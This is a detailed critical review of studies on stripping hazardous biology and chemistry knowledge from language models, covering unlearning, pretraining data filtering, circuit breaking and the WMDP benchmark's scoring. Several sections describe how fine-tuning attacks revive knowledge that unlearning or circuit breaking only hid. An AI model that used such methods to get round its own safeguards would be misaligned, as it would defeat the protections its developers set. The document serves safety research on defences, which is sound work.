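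Deeb and Roger checked for this problem with their invented birthdays. A model that had never learned them scored at most 31.2% after training on T, a little above chance. They report no such check for the three sets of pretrained facts, for which they would have needed a model that had never seen the facts. Shared patterns may therefore have inflated those recovery rates, but they would have to be very informative to account for most of the recovery.

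Feng and colleagues also found that recovery depends on the scoring method. Further training largely restored the original accuracy on WMDP-Bio when they scored models by the letter chosen. Accuracy did not recover in the same way with cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of the candidate answers without showing the list of options. In another experiment, they added a specially optimised prompt to the questions, and accuracy was 53.9% when the model chose a letter but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. A model still needs some information to choose the right letter, unless the options give it away, but someone who needed a written explanation might get much less from the model than its letter score suggests.

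A low recovery rate, however, does not prove that the facts were removed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, because reviving the facts in T would then leave those in V hidden. To check this, they built a model that still contained the birthdays but concealed only some people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the concealed birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect facts that are hidden fairly selectively, at least in an artificial case. It is hard to apply to a skill such as programming, which does not break down into independent facts.

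Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, showed that the retraining test can miss selectively hidden knowledge. They first reproduced Deeb and Roger's effect in a toy classification task, where retraining on one group of examples raised accuracy on another from 2% to 93%. They then unlearned the groups in stages, so that different mechanisms suppressed the first and second groups. Retraining on the second group then raised accuracy on the first to only 30%, while retraining on the first still raised accuracy on the second to 96%.

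Qian and colleagues saw a similar one-way barrier when they applied staged unlearning with RMU to Zephyr-7B. An evaluator who retrained on only the later groups would have found little recovery and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Retraining on ordinary prose also recovered more knowledge than retraining on multiple-choice questions, and the difference was largest where the staged method had seemed most robust.

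## Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment: a small drop close to chance

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge, and often leaves much of it in the weights. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to prevent models from learning it. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025), they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data and trained new models on the rest. They reported that filtering cut the models' margin above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% while preserving useful abilities. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on questions where guessing would score 25%.

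### How the comparison worked

A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and Chen and colleagues removed those above a chosen threshold. They trained models from scratch in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered. A filtered model might do worse simply because it had less training text, so they drew the filtered set from a larger pool and gave both models the same number of examples. By contrast, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which simulates classifiers of varying accuracy on children's stories in English and Spanish, a filter that wrongly removes harmless stories leaves its model with less training data.

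Chen and colleagues tested harmful knowledge with WMDP. Their harmless tests covered prose, code, maths, the general exam MMLU, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately, because an overly aggressive filter was most likely to do damage there. For the multiple-choice tests, they calculated a relative-performance score:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

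A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. Prose and code have no chance level, so for these they used perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text:

relative score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

This also gives 1 when nothing changes, but the two scales are otherwise hard to compare. If perplexity rises from 10 to 11, the score is 0.9, which does not mean the model has lost a tenth of its ability to write prose.

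Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any harmless test at the threshold they selected. Only the maths results were unclear across the thresholds they tried, with scores rising at some and falling at others.

### Where the 33% comes from

Chen and colleagues published the two WMDP scores, an error of 0.4 points on each, and the 33%. The rest of this calculation is arithmetic on those numbers.

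The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8. The relative score is therefore 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67, a reduction of 33%. The guessing correction divides both margins by 75, so the share of questions answered without guessing falls from about 11.6% to about 7.7%, also a one-third reduction.

Raw accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, or about 9% of its original value. The 33% figure is the fairer measure of lost knowledge, but it also means the filtered model kept about two-thirds of the little knowledge the baseline had.

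The errors matter more for the 33% than for the raw scores. Suppose that 0.4 is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a score, and that the errors in the two scores are independent. With the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for comparing two models, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57 points.

The drop of 2.9 points is about five times as large, so this kind of error is very unlikely to explain it. For the relative score, the errors count in proportion to the margins above chance:

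0.67 × √((0.4 / 5.8)² + (0.4 / 8.7)²) ≈ 0.055.

The reduction is then 33% with a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 44%. If the published 0.4 is instead the half-width of a 95% interval, the range narrows to about 28% to 39%.

Chen and colleagues do not explain what their 0.4 measures. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers, which can include the effects of retraining with a different random seed. Repeating a test on the same questions reveals only the noise in the answers. For a single run through all 3,668 WMDP questions, Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, twice the published figure. The 0.4 may therefore leave out the choice of questions, or it may be an average over several runs. An error of 0.8 on each score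 would widen the interval for the reduction to roughly 10% to 50%. Comparing the two models question by question would probably narrow the interval, since both answered the same questions, but Chen and colleagues report only the totals.

### Little room to fall

With a baseline of 33.7%, even a perfect filter could be expected to lower the score by only 8.7 points. Because of this floor effect, an error of one point in the filtered model's accuracy changes the relative score by more than 11 percentage points.

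Other models scored much further above chance, so their scores had more room to drop. Zephyr-7B scored at least 44% in every WMDP field before unlearning. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), published a month before the Anthropic experiment, reports scores of 84% in biology and 66% in chemistry for that model. Corrected for guessing, those scores are about 79% and 55%. Chen and colleagues describe their own models only as medium-sized.

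It is hard to say how Anthropic's filter would have affected a stronger model. A weak model probably learns mostly facts that appear in many documents, and a filter has to catch nearly all of those documents to remove such a fact. Rarer facts might be easier to remove, but a stronger model may need only one or two missed documents to learn them.

Clues in the answer options add to the uncertainty. The baseline scored too low to have relied much on picking the longest answer, but even a little help from clues matters when scores are this close to chance. If clues added four points to each model's score, the part due to knowledge would have fallen from 4.7 points to 1.8, a reduction of 62%. The published 33% reduction would then understate how much knowledge the filter removed.

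Chen and colleagues call the test a measure of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, but they do not specify which WMDP questions they used. More than half of the full set concerns cybersecurity, which their filter did not target, so including those questions would also have made the measured drop smaller.

### One threshold among several

The headline result comes from a single threshold, 0.939. Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds, plotted them all, and chose one that balanced safety and usefulness well. A developer has to choose some threshold, but picking a good result from several noisy ones tends to exaggerate the effect.

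Suppose five filters each remove exactly 30% of a model's knowledge about the island's ferries, and each measurement is typically off by five percentage points. The highest of the five measurements will average about 36%, even though the filters are equally good. The exaggeration may be smaller in the Anthropic experiment, because the team did not simply pick the largest drop. Training a new pair of models at 0.939 after choosing it would have shown whether the drop was exaggerated, but Chen and colleagues report no such check.

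### The best classifier did not make the best filter

Before training any models, Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. The simplest measured how densely a document used terms from a fixed list. The two most relevant here used language models. One used a small model that the team fine-tuned on labelled examples. The other used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, which the team gave written rules and asked to flag documents that broke them.

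They scored the classifiers by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model to scan everything and tried adding the larger one as a second stage.

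The WMDP score was slightly higher with the two-stage filter than with no filtering, while the small classifier alone lowered it. Adding the list of terms to the small classifier brought no consistent benefit, and Chen and colleagues chose the small classifier by itself.

The filter's two-stage design may partly explain this result. The larger model presumably judged only documents the small one had flagged, so it could return documents to the training data but could not catch any the small one had missed. Returning documents would weaken the filter, but it would not raise the score above the baseline. The slight rise may just be noise.

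Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents differed too much from real pretraining data. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless ones by answering MMLU chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it without refusal training write harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Real hazardous material might be a paragraph in a long paper or a digression in a forum thread, which is harder to recognise than a direct answer to an exam question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also graded text from versions of itself, which may have made its task easier. Chen and colleagues add that harm may be too nuanced to define in a short set of rules, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn from examples.

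F1 also depends on how common the target is. A classifier that catches 95% of documents about the island's ferries and wrongly flags 5% of all others would have an F1 of 0.95 on a test set with 500 documents of each kind. In a corpus of a million documents, of which 1,000 are about ferries, it would catch 950 of them but also flag 49,950 unrelated ones, and its F1 would be about 0.04. If the 50 ferry documents it misses include a full timetable, the model may still learn it.

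A document's subject is only a rough guide to what a model learns from it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study that removes medical text, notes that some documents improve a capability without directly containing the relevant knowledge. *DataComp-LM* (2024) raises a similar doubt about quality filters. It compares the filters' agreement with human judgements to the performance of models trained on the filtered data, and suggests that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful training documents.

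In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, more accurate classifiers made better filters when each removed exactly 20% of the text. That study tested its classifiers on real papers and web pages, while Chen and colleagues used synthetic documents and do not report how much text each filter removed. An F1 score can help rule out poor classifiers, but when scores on synthetic documents are as close as 0.96 and 0.94, only training a model on the filtered data can show which filter removes more knowledge.

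They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, which is evidence that the filter was precise. To measure its recall, they would have had to look for hazardous text among the documents it kept.

### WMDP on both sides of the test

Chen and colleagues used WMDP to make the harmful test documents, to choose among filters and thresholds, and to measure the final result. A classifier could do well on those documents while missing equally hazardous text on topics that WMDP leaves out, and the final WMDP score would not reveal this. *DETER* (2026), a study of a related method, warns of a similar problem in its own tests. It used one classifier both to select training data and to build some of the test sets, so the two may share blind spots.

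The overlap may not have had much effect, since Chen and colleagues say they used the synthetic documents to evaluate classifiers, not to train them. It also can't explain why the two-stage filter failed, because a classifier that was especially good at recognising answers to WMDP questions should have lowered the WMDP score more. Still, holding back some of the questions for the final test would have given a cleaner measurement.

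### What Chen and colleagues claimed and left for later

They concluded that filtering can effectively separate harmful from harmless data and make models safer without making them less useful. O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the results as similar to that study's. He wrote that the two teams had used different methods to reach the same broad conclusion, which was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results. The experiment is decent evidence that a filter can remove some hazardous knowledge with little measured loss of usefulness. But the filter left about two-thirds of the baseline's measured knowledge in place, so "effectively separate" is too strong.

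The experiment also relied on multiple-choice questions to measure harmful knowledge. Chen and colleagues left to future work the question of how much of the reduction someone could reverse by fine-tuning the model on harmful text or putting such text in the prompt. They also hoped for more accurate classifiers and filters that estimate each document's influence on a model's harmful abilities instead of judging its subject.

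In a later collaboration with Anthropic, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that filtered models strongly resisted fine-tuning on dangerous material, while a model treated with unlearning recovered almost to the baseline. They measured how well the models predicted text, not how they scored on WMDP. When they labeled only half of the data and treated the rest as harmless, filtering removed the target knowledge much less effectively than their own method, which confines such knowledge to parts of the network that a developer can delete. Anthropic's summary of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, acknowledges that some hazardous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

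## Deep Ignorance: the same filter measured by different question formats

Anthropic's baseline scored only 8.7 points above chance, and Chen and colleagues measured harmful knowledge with multiple-choice accuracy alone. *Deep Ignorance* improves on both points. It is by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit that publishes open language models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their baseline answered about half of WMDP-Bio correctly, and they scored the same models in more than one question format. After correction for guessing, the results in one format suggest that filtering removed about half of the baseline's knowledge, while the results in another suggest that it removed all of it.

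### The models and the filter

All the models have the same design and 6.9 billion parameters (weights). Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion of which were English web text. The last 50 billion, called the annealing phase, contained a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. O'Brien and colleagues included the extra science partly to raise the baseline's WMDP-Bio score, so that a filter would have something to remove. To keep the amount of training equal, they repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models.

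The filter flags documents using a list of specialist terms, and a small classifier can then restore any that it classifies as harmless. The strong filter, which uses only the list, removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from the annealing phase. The weak filter is the same in the main phase but adds the classifier in the annealing phase, where it removed 4.96%. Either version needs less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

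O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much text rather than too little. The discarded text includes an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short and a news story about oil prices. Removing this harmless material did little visible damage to general performance. The average score on four general tests was 56.05% for the baseline, 55.53% with the strong filter and 57.88% with the weak one.

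### Clues in the answer options

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and a language model can also use subtler clues. To measure how much such clues help, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Their own baseline model scored 52.79% when given both the question and the options.

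Llama 3.3 scored highest of the three models. Leaked benchmark questions are unlikely to explain its score, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone. If their successes had been independent, all three would have answered only about 179 of the same questions correctly, so they were probably responding to the same features of the options. O'Brien and colleagues set these shortcut questions aside and called the other 868 robust.

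The division is useful but imperfect, because a model that knows biology can sometimes recognise the one true statement among three false ones without seeing the question. A shortcut question may therefore still test knowledge. The results support this, since the strong filter lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions from 73.33% to 49.14%, and removing biology papers should not make a model worse at spotting the longest answer.

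Some clues also remain in the robust set, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models got it wrong. Subtracting the 405 shortcut questions from each model's published total of correct answers gives approximate options-only scores on the robust questions of 33.5% for Llama 3.3, 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. Llama 3.3's score is too high to be luck, though OLMo 2's could be.

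### Scoring answers without showing the options

Cloze scoring takes away the list of options altogether. The difference is easiest to see on an invented question about the ferry island:

*Why does the blue ferry skip its noon sailing on Thursdays?*

- A. The crew has lunch.
- B. The harbour is closed.
- C. The market boats take up the north pier until about one o'clock.
- D. The fuel barge is late.

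In the usual multiple-choice format, the prompt contains the question and all four options, and the model answers with a letter. The right answer is C, but someone who had never heard of the island might choose it anyway because it is the longest and most specific option.

With cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question. The program runs the model four times, once for each answer, and records how probable the model makes each token of that answer. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities would favour short answers, since every extra token lowers the total. O'Brien and colleagues therefore use the average:

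score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to token i after the question and the earlier tokens. Suppose answer A has 5 tokens and a total of −12.5, while answer C has 13 tokens and a total of −26. C has the better average, −2.0 against −2.5, despite its lower total, so the program marks the model correct. A model that had never learned about the market boats would assign lower probabilities to the words in C. Its average for C might be −3.1, and the program would choose A.

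The model never sees two options at once, so it can't pick the longest one or rule out implausible ones. But some questions don't make sense without their list of options, such as "Which of these boats is the slowest?" or any question with "all of the above" among the answers. O'Brien and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model identify 197 such questions and used the other 1,076.

Cloze scoring also favors answers that read like ordinary prose, so an awkwardly worded correct answer can score lower than a familiar-sounding wrong one. A model with no relevant knowledge may therefore score somewhat above or below 25%, which makes the correction for guessing less exact than when the model answers with a letter.

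### Half the knowledge or all of it

In the scores below, the figures in brackets are the shares of questions known after the guessing correction.

| Questions | Format | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | Letters | 52.79% (37%) | 39.91% (20%) | 41.16% (22%) |
| 405 shortcut | Letters | 73.33% (64%) | 49.14% (32%) | 56.79% (42%) |
| 868 robust | Letters | 43.20% (24%) | 34.68% (13%) | 33.87% (12%) |
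| 1,076 without a list | Cloze | 36.34% (15%) | 24.44% (−1%) | 26.77% (2%) |

The strong filter reduces the share known by 46% on the full set and by 47% on the robust questions. Excluding the shortcut questions lowers every model's score but barely changes the proportion of knowledge that the filter appears to remove. Under cloze scoring, the strongly filtered model scores slightly below chance, so the filter seems to have removed all of the baseline's measured knowledge.

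Sampling error probably doesn't explain the disagreement. If the two models' errors are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 27% to 67% on the robust questions and starts at about 82% on cloze. However, the two sets differ in their questions as well as their formats. Scoring the same questions in both formats would have shown how much of the disagreement is due to format.

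The question format also affects which safeguard looks best. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a chosen subject. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did on the robust questions, but slightly less under cloze scoring. The ranking of the two filters also depends on the format. The weakly filtered model scored lower than the other filtered model on the robust questions and higher on cloze, though both differences are small enough to be noise.

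The cloze result is free of option clues, but it offers a smaller range in which to measure a drop, because the baseline is only 11.3 points above chance on cloze, compared with 18.2 on the robust questions. A score of 24.44% on 1,076 questions is also compatible with a true accuracy of about 27%, or nearly 3% of the answers known.

Cloze scoring may also miss some knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was not filtered for this study, gets 64.63% on the robust questions but 46.28% on cloze. After correcting for guessing, these scores imply that it knows 53% of the answers on the robust questions and 28% on cloze. Gemma-3 4B beats the *Deep Ignorance* baseline by nine points on the robust questions, but the two are almost level on cloze. Gemma may have knowledge that cloze scoring fails to detect, or it may just be better at multiple-choice tests, and the scores are consistent with both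 explanations.

### Small mismatches between the tables

Some of the published figures differ between tables. The baseline's score on the 868 robust questions is 42.97%, 43.20% or 43.55% depending on the table, which corresponds to 373, 375 or 378 right answers. The strong filter's score is 34.68% in one table and 35.37% in another, a difference of six answers.

The strong filter's row is also inconsistent. Its scores on the shortcut and robust questions combine to 39.28% on the full set, but the table gives 39.91%. The same calculation matches the table exactly for the baseline and the weak filter. The version that O'Brien and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the figures from the 2025 preprint, including the 39.91%.

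None of this affects the main comparison. With 39.28%, the reduction on the full set would be 49% instead of 46%. There is a larger mismatch on LAMBADA, a general-ability test of predicting the last word of a passage. The baseline scores 47.08% in one table and 51.87% in another. Its general average uses the lower figure, so the weak filter's apparent advantage on general tests may be mostly an artefact.

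### Where the remaining points come from

The filtered models still score about 34% to 35% on the robust questions, well above chance. Some of the facts may have survived the filter, because a document can discuss a subject without using much of its specialist vocabulary, and a model may learn a fact from a passing mention. The models might have learned such facts too weakly to make the right answer the most probable text, but well enough to choose it more often when the prompt lists all four options, which would explain this pattern of scores.

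The model might also use general biology, which the filter aims to leave in the training data. For example, a model that could rule out one wrong option on every question and guessed among the other three would score 33.3%. After the correction for guessing, it would appear to know 11% of the answers, close to the 12% and 13% of the filtered models, although it knew none of them. This kind of elimination needs the list of options, so it would not work under cloze scoring.

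Finally, the models may have learned habits that help with multiple-choice tests in any subject. The options-only scores suggest how much this could matter. On the robust questions, the three larger models averaged 29.7% when they saw only the answer options. If the baseline and strongly filtered models could also score 29.7% from clues alone, their full scores would be 13.5 and 5.0 points above that level, so filtering would have reduced the margin by 63%. Using Llama 3.3's options-only score of 33.5% instead, the reduction would be 88%. These figures are rough because a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be worse at using clues than a model ten times its size.

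Another experiment supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' internal activity while the models answered questions, using an alteration tuned on a small set of other questions. This raised the filtered models' scores in the letter format, which surprised the researchers, but did not raise their cloze scores. The researchers suspect that the alteration brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If it had uncovered hidden facts, the cloze scores would probably have risen too.

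Elimination and test-taking habits could plausibly account for most of the remaining score, and the filter probably removed more than half of what the baseline knew. But the cloze result cannot rule out that the filtered models still know some of the facts. A simple check would be to give them the robust options without the questions. If they still scored 34%, the questions would be contributing nothing to the score. O'Brien and colleagues report this test only for the three larger models.

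### Practice with the test format

A filter could also lower scores without removing any important biology. Training data contains exam questions, and a filter that discards biology exams removes some practice at answering multiple-choice questions by letter. The filtered model might then do worse only because it is less used to the format.

To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from the practice part of MMLU, after using their term list to remove relevant biology. On the robust questions, the baseline rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered model from 33.87% to 35.83%. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points.

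This is good evidence that unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap. If it did, the filtered model should have gained more from the practice. O'Brien and colleagues think both models had already had enough practice, since the annealing phase included 8.4 billion tokens of instructions and answers. They conclude that the filtered model's lower score most likely reflects genuine ignorance.

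That conclusion fits the difference between the two models better than it fits the filtered model's score. The control does not explain why the filtered model still scores nine points above chance, because practice in answering by letter is little evidence of whether a model uses clues or facts. The control also covered only the weak filter and the letter format.

### False documents that raised scores

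O'Brien and colleagues tested whether adding false information would make a model more ignorant than filtering alone. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific papers that accompany WMDP-Bio in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced much of the content with garbled references to school-level cell biology and was close to nonsense. They mixed each version into the training data for the annealing phase of a strongly filtered model.

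In Deep Ignorance, the researchers expected training on false documents to lower scores on the hazard proxy, but it often raised them. It is as if training a model on newsletters with the wrong sailing times improved its score on a quiz about the ferry schedule.

False statements should not teach a model the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the false text made the models more attuned to biology in general, which helped them exploit patterns in the test. They also suspect that the models formed no coherent wrong beliefs because the papers were rewritten one at a time, without a consistent set of false facts.

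Part of the effect may come from accurate biology that remained in the altered papers. For the subtler version, Claude was told to leave common knowledge alone and change only advanced material, and it may also have missed things it was supposed to change. Even so, a small gain on these questions could be mistaken for new knowledge by anyone who saw only the score, since scores can rise after a model trains on text deliberately written to be wrong. The results appear only in charts, so it is hard to say how many of the filtered models' remaining points could have arisen in a similar way.

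### A filter and a test from the same papers

For examples of the text the filter should catch, O'Brien and colleagues used Li and colleagues' unlearning data, a collection of 24,453 biology papers that includes those used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. They drew the filter's list of terms from these papers and used the papers as the main examples for the classifier.

Suppose the islanders write their ferry quiz from old issues of the harbour newsletter, then build a filter from the vocabulary of the same issues. If a filtered model fails the quiz, the filter evidently catches text that resembles the newsletter. But the filter might still miss sailors' letters that describe the same ferries in different words, and the quiz would be unlikely to show this if its questions only covered what was in the newsletter.

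The overlap is closer than in Anthropic's experiment, where the classifiers did not train on WMDP material. It is still legitimate, because nobody trained the models on the questions, and a filter for this subject should remove the papers behind them. But it is unclear how far the result extends beyond WMDP-Bio.

The filter's breadth is some reassurance that it was not narrowly aimed at the exam's sources. It removed 8.42% of the about 410 million documents in the main training phase, or roughly 34.5 million, which is some 1,400 times the number of papers in the collection. It discarded basketball reports because they mentioned a pandemic, so it must also have removed a great deal of related material that WMDP-Bio does not cover.

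It is harder to judge how much relevant material the filter missed. On held-out labelled documents, the term list caught 98% of those it should have, but most of these were papers from the same collection, or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been very laborious. They argue instead that recall must have been sufficient, since the WMDP-Bio score fell to near chance. This argument uses the benchmark to test both the model and the filter, and any hazardous topic missing from the original collection could go unnoticed in both.

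A better test would be to build the filter from some of the papers and use only questions based on the others. Outsiders can't easily do this, because Li and colleagues have not published which question came from which paper.

### Stated limits and public claims

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they used performance on WMDP-Bio as their target and did not try to define which biological knowledge a model should lack. A developer filtering a real product would have to define this, and much of the relevant knowledge has peaceful uses. They also note that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect.

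Deep Ignorance is also limited in scope. It studied text-only models of one size, with no separate instruction training, and measured knowledge of one subject with multiple-choice questions. The six comparable open models it tested were trained on far more data, and all of them beat its baseline on the full benchmark. Larger models might learn more from whatever a filter misses. Filtering also did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt, and the researchers doubt that it can prevent behaviour, such as abusive language, that requires no precise knowledge.

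Public descriptions of the results are stronger than the scores support. In a blog post, O'Brien and colleagues write that their best filters reduced WMDP-Bio performance to near-random chance, which fits the cloze scores but not the 34% to 35% on the robust questions. The University of Oxford quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts to train it further. But the filtered models kept about half of the baseline's margin above chance in the letter format, and they still had the general biology on which more specialised knowledge builds. Only further training can test whether that is enough for them to learn the rest.

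## Deep Ignorance: what further training revealed

Further training helps show whether the filtered models lacked the biology knowledge or had some that the questions did not elicit. A little training on almost any data may restore suppressed knowledge, but a model that lacks the knowledge has to be taught it.

Suppose two models fail the ferry quiz. One learned the timetable, but later training makes it falter whenever ferries come up. The other never saw the timetable. The islanders train both on a book of cake recipes, which contains no sailing times. If the first model then starts to answer correctly, it must already have known the timetable. The second should not improve. If the islanders instead train both models on the timetable itself, both may improve, and it is harder to tell why.

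O'Brien and colleagues gave the Deep Ignorance models both kinds of training, using encyclopedia articles instead of the recipes and biology papers instead of the timetable.

### Comparison models that hide what they know

A test for hidden knowledge must be able to find it in a model that has it, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested copies of the baseline protected with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity on a chosen subject. They chose this method because earlier benchmarking had found it the best available at resisting tampering. A second version added latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withhold unwanted answers while its internal activity is disturbed to bring them out. Both versions started as the baseline, so they had learned whatever biology the baseline had learned.

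The baseline's download page, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists scores from before the extra training. The bracketed figures are the shares of questions known after correcting for guessing. The letter scores differ slightly between the team's tables.

| Model | Robust questions, letters | Cloze | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.97% (24%) | 36.34% (15%) | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% (14%) | 24.44% (−1%) | 55.53% |
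| Weak filter | 33.99% (12%) | 26.77% (2%) | 57.88% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49% (6%) | 29.09% (5%) | 54.11% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.42% (3%) | 24.44% (−1%) | 56.43% |

The strongly filtered model and the circuit-broken model, which is last in the table, both answer 263 of the 1,076 cloze questions correctly. When they answer by letter, the circuit-broken model scores lower. Someone who had only these scores would probably misidentify which model was never trained on the biology papers.

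### Training on unrelated text

The encyclopedia articles separated them. During benign fine-tuning, the circuit-broken models quickly regained proxy knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

Although an encyclopedia contains some biology, the circuit-broken models probably did not improve by learning answers from it, because the filtered models were trained on the same articles and did not improve.

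Scores can also rise because extra training repairs a damaged model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr-7B that unlearning had broadly damaged. Retraining raised its accuracy on the removed subject by about 17 percentage points, but its general accuracy also rose from 26% to 55%, so at least part of the gain on the removed subject came from general recovery. The circuit-broken Deep Ignorance models had little damage to repair, since one scored two points below the baseline on general tests and the other scored slightly above it.

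Knowledge already in the weights is therefore by far the most likely source of the recovery. Other unlearned models behave similarly. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that training an unlearned model on text from one WMDP field, either biology or cybersecurity, brought back its knowledge of the other. The new text is unlikely to have supplied that knowledge, since a model can hardly learn virology from papers on software flaws.

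Benign fine-tuning is the cleaner of the two tests because a rise in the score has few explanations other than knowledge the model already had. The filtered models' scores did not rise, as expected if the knowledge were absent. This is some evidence of absence because the same training did expose knowledge in the circuit-broken models. There is also no obvious reason for the filtered models to have suppressed knowledge, since suppression normally comes from a later stage of training, such as refusal training or unlearning, and these models had neither.

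Even so, the result doesn't show that the filtered models know nothing. They may have learned some facts weakly from passing mentions that the filter missed. Training on unrelated text would not strengthen that knowledge and might weaken it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught a model invented facts and then trained it on unrelated ones. The model became much worse at producing the invented facts, but its ability to recognise them held up better. Encyclopedia text is also a weak test for suppressed knowledge, since unlearned models tend to recover more when the new text is closer to the removed subject.

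### Missing facts and impaired reading

Another experiment helps explain why circuit breaking failed so easily. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. In a blog post about the work, they report that the filtered model scored near chance without the abstract but almost as well as the baseline when given it.

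Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking evidently interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. It can do this without erasing stored facts, and the benign fine-tuning results suggest that it leaves them largely intact.

The filtered models could follow an abstract on the removed subject and choose the right letter, so neither poor reading nor the question format explains why they failed without it. The most likely explanation is that they did not know the facts. The experiment shows little about how well the models could reason with the material, because Claude had instructions to make the questions trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

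### Training on the removed subject

O'Brien and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the models on the same biology papers they had used to build their filter. Training ran for up to 10,000 steps and covered about 305 million tokens. The papers include those on which the WMDP-Bio questions are based, so the training gave the models a strong opportunity to score well on that benchmark.

Every model improved with further training. The circuit-broken model returned to the baseline's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models were still "noticeably worse" than the baseline at the end, according to the blog post.

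Deep Ignorance presents these results as curves, with no table of final scores, so the exact size of the remaining gap is unpublished. The strongly filtered model started 11.9 points below the baseline on cloze. A noticeable gap after 10,000 steps could mean that training had closed a fifth of that distance or most of it.

Deep Ignorance counts a filter as tamper-resistant if the model's WMDP-Bio score stays below the baseline after tampering, so a model that had regained nine-tenths of the difference between its original score and the baseline would still pass. The paper claims tamper-resistance rather than "tamper-robustness" because the researchers do not expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data.

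### Why recovery proves less than failure to recover

The biology papers could teach the answers, so the filtered models' gains are weak evidence of what those models had learned beforehand. Suppose a filtered model scores 27% on the ferry quiz and 40% after training on the timetable, while the baseline scores 70%. After correcting for guessing, the filtered model's share of known answers rises from about 3% to 20%, compared with 60% for the baseline. The 17-point gain may be new knowledge from the timetable, or the timetable may have restored partial knowledge from earlier training.

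The missing 40% is more informative. If the model had contained those answers but suppressed them, training on ferries should have removed the suppression, and the timetable would have supplied the answers again. A model that still falls short after both kinds of help needed more than help retrieving what it already knew. Similarly, the filtered Deep Ignorance models' failure to catch up with the baseline is strong evidence that much of the baseline's knowledge was not easy to recover from their weights.

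The inference extends only to knowledge "within easy reach". A model trained on little virology may also learn slowly from virology papers, much as a reader without the vocabulary gets less out of a textbook. Part of the shortfall may therefore reflect missing background rather than the missing facts that the questions test. Missing background is also a kind of absent knowledge, but its effect makes the gap a poor measure of how many facts the filter removed.

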